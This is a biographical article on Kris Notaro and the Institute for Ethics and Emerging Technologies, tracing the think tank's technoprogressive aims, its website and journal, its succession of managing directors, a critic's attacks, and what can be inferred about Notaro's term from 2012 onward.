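# Kris Notaro: philosophy training and work as managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies

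## The IEET and the job of managing director

Kris Notaro is a writer and a former managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a small American think tank that studies the social effects of new technology. Notaro wrote for the institute before becoming its managing director. When the IEET announced Notaro's appointment in October 2012, it introduced them as a "long-time IEET contributor".

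### Origins and aims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes founded the IEET in 2004. It is a non-profit organisation registered in Connecticut, and in 2012 its postal address was a room at Trinity College in Hartford, where Hughes worked. Most of the people associated with it are fellows and affiliate scholars rather than staff. The institute gives these titles to thinkers whose work it wants to promote.

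The institute calls its outlook "technoprogressive", a term its *2024 Progress Report & 2025 Plans* (2024) uses for the belief that technological progress can benefit people if the technologies are safe and fairly distributed. This belief starts from the idea that people are happiest when they have rational control over their own lives. Science and technology give them one kind of control by reducing ignorance, toil, pain and disease, and democracy gives them another through civil liberties and elections. As technology becomes more powerful, democratic control over it must also grow, or only a few people will get the benefits while everyone bears the risks.

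This puts technoprogressives at odds with both bioconservatives, who want to forbid human enhancement, and enthusiasts, who want it left unregulated. Human enhancement means using drugs, genetic changes or devices to take people beyond ordinary human abilities. The institute defends the individual's right to use enhancements and also wants the state to test them and widen access. It asks how much clinical testing a genetic enhancement should need, when parents may choose enhancements for their children, and which therapies belong in a universal health plan and which in the market.

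The IEET's link with transhumanism is close but was awkward from the start. Transhumanists hold that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human biological limits, and Hughes and Bostrom were both leading figures in the World Transhumanist Association, the movement's main international body. In *A New Focus for the IEET*, a letter to supporters posted in November 2016 (IEET, 2016), Hughes wrote that he and his colleagues had wanted a left-of-centre policy think tank that would work in tandem with the association. They limited it to people who agreed that governments should exist, be democratic and provide public goods, which kept out some of the movement's political quarrels. They also left the word "transhumanism" out of the name so that academics who did not share the movement's beliefs could take part without its stigma.

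According to the same letter, the institute soon had two audiences. To futurists it argued for progressive politics, against libertarians and people with no interest in politics. To progressive movements it argued that new technologies could be liberating if governments regulated them well and made them widely available. It set up five programmes for this work:

- the "longevity dividend", the argument that slowing ageing would benefit society as a whole;
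- the rights of persons, including non-human ones, together with reproductive and disability rights;
- criticism of the way films and fiction portray technology;
- the reduction of catastrophic risks;
- "Cyborg Buddha", on what technologies that act on the brain might do to moral and spiritual life.

Hughes wrote that this was an agenda for an organisation with a budget of several million dollars, and that the IEET had been getting by on "a couple of tens of thousands of dollars a year". He was arguing for a change of course, which gave him a reason to stress how thinly the institute had spread itself, but the figure is still a useful guide to its size. Whoever ran its office had to cover five large subjects with very little money.

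### The website and the journal

The IEET published in two quite different ways, which are easy to confuse because both appeared under its name. One was the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, now the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, which dates from 1998, before the institute was founded. It is peer-reviewed, meaning that other scholars assess a paper before the editor accepts it. Its editor-in-chief is the philosopher Mark Walker, and it invites work that mainstream journals avoid as too speculative or interdisciplinary.

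The other was the website, ieet.org, which carried essays, opinion pieces and news. It had an editor but no referees, and readers criticised pieces in the comments after they were published. An article on ieet.org is therefore not an academic publication in the way a paper in the journal is, even when its author is an academic.

A copy of the site saved in mid-October 2012, within weeks of Notaro's appointment, shows the mixture of material on it. The IEET was asking for short science fiction, technoprogressive policy papers and interns. The newest items included pieces on 3D printing, leadership, witch killings in Africa, and architecture in sand dunes. The most popular article of the previous month, L.S. McGill's "The Radicalness Of 3D Printing", had 8,170 hits and 13 comments after about ten days. A piece on Bitcoin as a way of redistributing wealth was sixth, with 3,621 hits. A hit is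 a single page load, so the number of readers was probably smaller.

That day's long essay was by Hughes himself. He argued that Buddhists could accept drugs and brain devices as aids to virtue, and that a chemically improved character would be no less authentic than an unmedicated one, because Buddhism teaches that there is no enduring self. A reader replied at length that Hughes had misunderstood the doctrine of no-self and that a compassion drug would leave its user with nothing once it wore off. The essay had an abstract and scholarly references, but it went through the same public channel as everything else on the site. The managing director's central task was to keep that channel supplied.

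### Executive director and managing director

Hughes has headed the institute as executive director throughout the period that concerns Notaro, always while holding another job. The title page of *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) lists him as executive director of the IEET, editor of its journal and lecturer in public policy at Trinity College. By December 2012 his work at the college had grown, according to an author's note in the journal *Zygon* (Hughes, 2012). He was still a lecturer, but he also directed Trinity's office of institutional research and planning and chaired its institutional review board (the committee that vets research on human subjects).

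The post of managing director became full-time because of Hughes's other duties. The best evidence is a notice to supporters dated 16 December 2011. *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012* (Hughes, 2011) announced that Mike Treder was leaving the post after three years and that Hank Pellissier would take over. Hughes explained that a promotion at Trinity had been about to leave him less time to run the IEET, so he persuaded Treder to come on full-time. The managing director would do the daily work that the executive director no longer had time for.

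Treder had helped recruit Hughes to transhumanism in 2001, had worked with him on the board of the World Transhumanist Association, and was involved in founding the IEET. Before becoming managing director he ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Hughes credited him above all with recruiting dozens of new contributors, fellows and affiliate scholars, and with patiently editing their very different contributions. Treder was now to become a fellow of the institute. Hughes looked forward to seeing more of Treder's own writing once he had less of other people's to edit, which suggests that editing was a large part of the job.

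Pellissier became managing director only a year after Treder recruited him as a writer. In that time his articles had drawn more hits than anyone else's and received pages of comments. Hughes wanted him to help the institute grow by raising money, building a more international network of collaborators and organising meetings. Hughes's notice included Pellissier's own list of duties: fundraising, managing the website, publishing new articles and organising conferences.

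Most of Pellissier's statement was about the conferences. The first was to be "The Moral Brain", at New York University from 30 March to 1 April 2012. He planned later events on Cyborg Buddha, on technology and secularisation, and on enhancing the intelligence of animals. He wrote that each depended on donations and asked readers to give. The statement describes his plans and is not evidence that he carried them out. At least the New York meeting went ahead. In his 2016 letter, Hughes lists it among the events that the IEET co-sponsored, and says that it brought together researchers on the neuroscience of morality and philosophers who were debating moral enhancement.

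Treder and Pellissier were both in charge of the website and its writers, but the rest of the job varied. Treder gave much of his remaining time to finding new people, while Pellissier planned to focus on money and events. Handling writers' work was still part of the job when Steven Umbrello took over in April 2016. The IEET (2016) told would-be contributors to email their articles directly to him, "as per usual business". What the job paid, if anything, is unknown.

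The notice of December 2011 also recorded that Bostrom had stepped down after six years as chairman of the board and become a senior fellow. Hughes said that Bostrom had long had more than enough to do at the Future of Humanity Institute, which he ran at Oxford University, and that his colleagues had begged him to stay as long as he did. With Bostrom in an honorary role and Hughes, the other founder, busy at Trinity, the managing director was the officer with the most time for the institute. Notaro took over the managing director's duties from Pellissier ten months later.

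### Reputation in 2012 and a persistent critic

By then the site was well known enough to have regular opponents. The institute had left the word "transhumanist" out of its name, but Wesley J. Smith (2012), a lawyer and consultant to the Center for Bioethics and Culture, called it "one of the major transhumanist Websites" in June 2012. He added that its writers took seriously the "nonsense" of uploading minds into computers.

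Smith's larger charge was that transhumanism is a substitute religion, a "desperate attempt" to get the benefits of faith from a materialist view of the world. As evidence he cited an IEET survey of its readers, in which 59.88% were atheists, 10.78% agnostics, 10.78% Christians, 3.59% Buddhists and 3.59% Muslims. The poll was probably small, since every percentage Smith quoted fits a total of 167 answers. It is also weak support for his conclusion, because one would expect mostly unbelieving readers whether transhumanism filled the place of a lost faith or merely appealed to people who had no religion and did not miss it.

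Smith also criticized Hughes by name, writing that a transhumanist Buddhist is a contradiction in terms because transhumanists believe that matter is all there is and Buddhists believe that the material world is an illusion. Hughes's essay of that October was not written as a reply, but it shows why he would not have accepted this argument. His Buddhism was openly a modern Western interpretation that borrowed from several traditions. His argument relied on the doctrine of no-self and the cultivation of virtue, and did not depend on the physical world being unreal.

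The IEET's direct replies to Smith concerned a different subject, the moral standing of animals. Smith believes in human exceptionalism, the view that humans have a unique worth simply because they are human. In a February 2011 First Things post, *Transhumanists Launch Campaign for Animal Personhood*, he argued that this belief is the main philosophical obstacle to transhumanism, and that transhumanists therefore need to reduce humans to "merely another animal in the forest".

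George Dvorsky, who later chaired the institute, had answered an earlier version of the argument on the IEET site in 2006. He wrote that it is a tautology to say humans have value because they are human, and he thought concern should extend to every creature capable of conscious experience and complex emotion. The objection has some force, but a defender of Smith could reply that every theory of value has to stop somewhere, and that stopping at consciousness needs as much defence as stopping at humanity.

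The tone had become less civil by April 2013, during preparations for a conference on non-human personhood at Yale. After Smith attacked the event in *National Review*, the IEET (2013) called him a "biocon bombast-blower" ("biocon" is short for bioconservative). In the same post, it reported with some satisfaction that the publicity had brought conference sign-ups and new Facebook followers.

### The institute in 2025 and 2026

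Hughes is still executive director and Umbrello still managing director, and the IEET also lists Marcelo Rinesi as chief technology officer. Hughes now works at the University of Massachusetts Boston, whose Applied Ethics Center has been the institute's partner since 2022. The collaboration began when the centre's director, Nir Eisikovits, a self-described "techno skeptic", met Hughes and enjoyed arguing with him (Eisikovits and Stubbs, 2025, *AI Ethics at UMass Boston*). It has produced policy papers, a podcast, and postdoctoral fellowships on the future of work and on devices that connect brains to machines. A bequest from the Otten Trust, worth more than half a million dollars by June 2024, has greatly changed the institute's finances since 2012. The IEET's blog has moved to Substack, where the institute introduced a newsletter, *The Technoprogressive*, in May 2025.

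## Notaro's training, term in office and later work

### From intern to managing director

In an appeal for donations from late December 2012, Hughes described the IEET's new managing director as "a former intern and aspiring philosophy graduate student", which suggests that Notaro hoped to begin graduate work in philosophy but had not yet started. Hughes did not name a university, a first degree or the branch of philosophy that interested Notaro.

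The post did not require an advanced degree. Umbrello became managing director two months before finishing a bachelor's degree in philosophy at the University of Toronto, according to his curriculum vitae (2019).

Hughes recommended Notaro to supporters mainly for practical reasons. Notaro had been an activist in several progressive political movements and knew how policy-oriented non-profits worked. Notaro also lived in Connecticut, unlike earlier managing directors, so the two could meet in person.

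The position opened when Pellissier left in October 2012 to start his own website, Transhumanity. Hughes felt "bittersweet" about losing him and wrote that Notaro was very eager to take his place.

### The site that Notaro took over

Pellissier left behind a much busier website. According to the same appeal, in ten months the IEET had published 731 articles, posted 517 links to video and audio, and signed up 67 new contributors. Each figure was higher than the total for 2010 and 2011 combined. Hughes was asking for money and had reason to present the year as a success, but counts of published items and contributors leave less room for exaggeration than his claim that the site's traffic matched that of major Washington think tanks.

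The comment section had also grown. The institute had adopted a "Right Speech" policy to keep discussion civil, and members Alex McGilvery and Peter Wicks moderated the comments. Pellissier had also begun collecting mobile phones for Madagascar and planning a book on technoprogressive approaches to Africa's future. Hughes did not say whether Notaro would take on either project. He praised Pellissier's essays as among the most widely read of 2011 and 2012, but did not discuss Notaro's own writing.

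### Work with Hughes and Rinesi

The first large event scheduled was the Yale conference on non-human personhood, which the IEET was organising with the Nonhuman Rights Project and the Yale Bioethics Program. Hughes expected it to run from 26 to 28 April 2013 and thought it would help to have Notaro living nearby, but it took place in December. In the IEET's letter of November 2016, Hughes called the conference a first because it brought together campaigners for the rights of great apes, whales and dolphins and philosophers working on the rights of robots and post-humans. He did not name the people who organised it, so it is unclear how much of the work Notaro did.

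Notaro's part in another plan is better documented. In an appeal to supporters, Hughes said that he, Notaro and Marcelo Rinesi, then the assistant director, had been discussing what to do after the Yale meeting. They saw an opening for a debate on structural unemployment, a lasting shortage of jobs caused by changes in the economy, and on a basic income guarantee, which would give everyone a minimum income whether or not they worked. Hughes argued that automation, globalisation and ageing populations were reducing the share of people in rich countries who could find paid work, just as the political right was trying to cut the safety net. He wanted a model of growth that would allow innovation without impoverishing large numbers of people.

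Hughes, Notaro and Rinesi all signed the appeal, but Hughes wrote it in the first person, so its wording and other opinions cannot be assumed to be Notaro's. One of those opinions, prompted by the then-recent school shooting at Sandy Hook, was that gun-control campaigners should prepare for a world in which people can make weapons on desktop machines.

The subject stayed on the institute's agenda. In a year-end appeal, *For a Longer, Brighter and More Just Future*, Hughes and Notaro (2014) listed "jobapocalypse" and ubiquitous surveillance among the risks that the IEET had tried to bring to public attention. The institute's journal also published a special issue on technological unemployment and basic income. Hughes later described the issue as widely cited but did not connect Notaro with it.

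In his 2016 letter, Hughes highlighted two other developments from these years. In 2013 the IEET surveyed its audience, who were most enthusiastic about anti-ageing work, followed by defining and promoting technoprogressivism. In 2016 Hughes used the second result to argue that the institute should make defining and promoting technoprogressivism its main business. In November 2014, American and European transhumanists ratified a Technoprogressive Declaration at a conference organised by the French group Technoprog!. In it, they called on technoprogressives to organise as a visible political tendency and to work with progressive movements and parties. Notaro was managing director at the time of both, but Hughes did not say who ran the survey or who represented the institute at the conference.

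### The length of the term

Notaro became managing director in early October 2012 but did not serve for the whole period until Umbrello took over in April 2016. On 12 April that year, the IEET told its members that Pellissier had resigned as managing director and that Umbrello, a former assistant managing director, would fill the vacancy. Pellissier must therefore have returned to the post after Notaro's appointment.

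Hughes and Notaro signed the year-end appeal on 20 December 2014 as executive director and managing director respectively. By then Notaro had served for more than two years, well over twice as long as Pellissier's first term. Notaro's term ended between the appeal and the spring of 2016. Umbrello gives his own starting date as 1 April, eleven days before the notice, which would make that the latest possible end date.

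The notice may point to an early departure, because in it the IEET thanked Pellissier for "years of dedicated professional leadership and management", although his first term had lasted only about ten months. If he served two full years in all, his second term must have begun by about February 2015, within weeks of the appeal that Notaro signed. This is weak evidence, because farewell messages are often generous and the writer may have included Pellissier's time as a contributor. Pellissier had also stayed in touch with the institute, which in June 2014 listed him with the novelist David Brin and the risk researcher Seth Baum for a conference on existential risks in Piedmont, California.

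Umbrello's earlier post as assistant managing director could have overlapped with Notaro's term, but the notice gives no dates for the post and does not mention Notaro or name the person Umbrello assisted. Hughes's letter that November names Umbrello but none of the former managing directors, so it does not explain why Notaro left or describe Notaro's later work.
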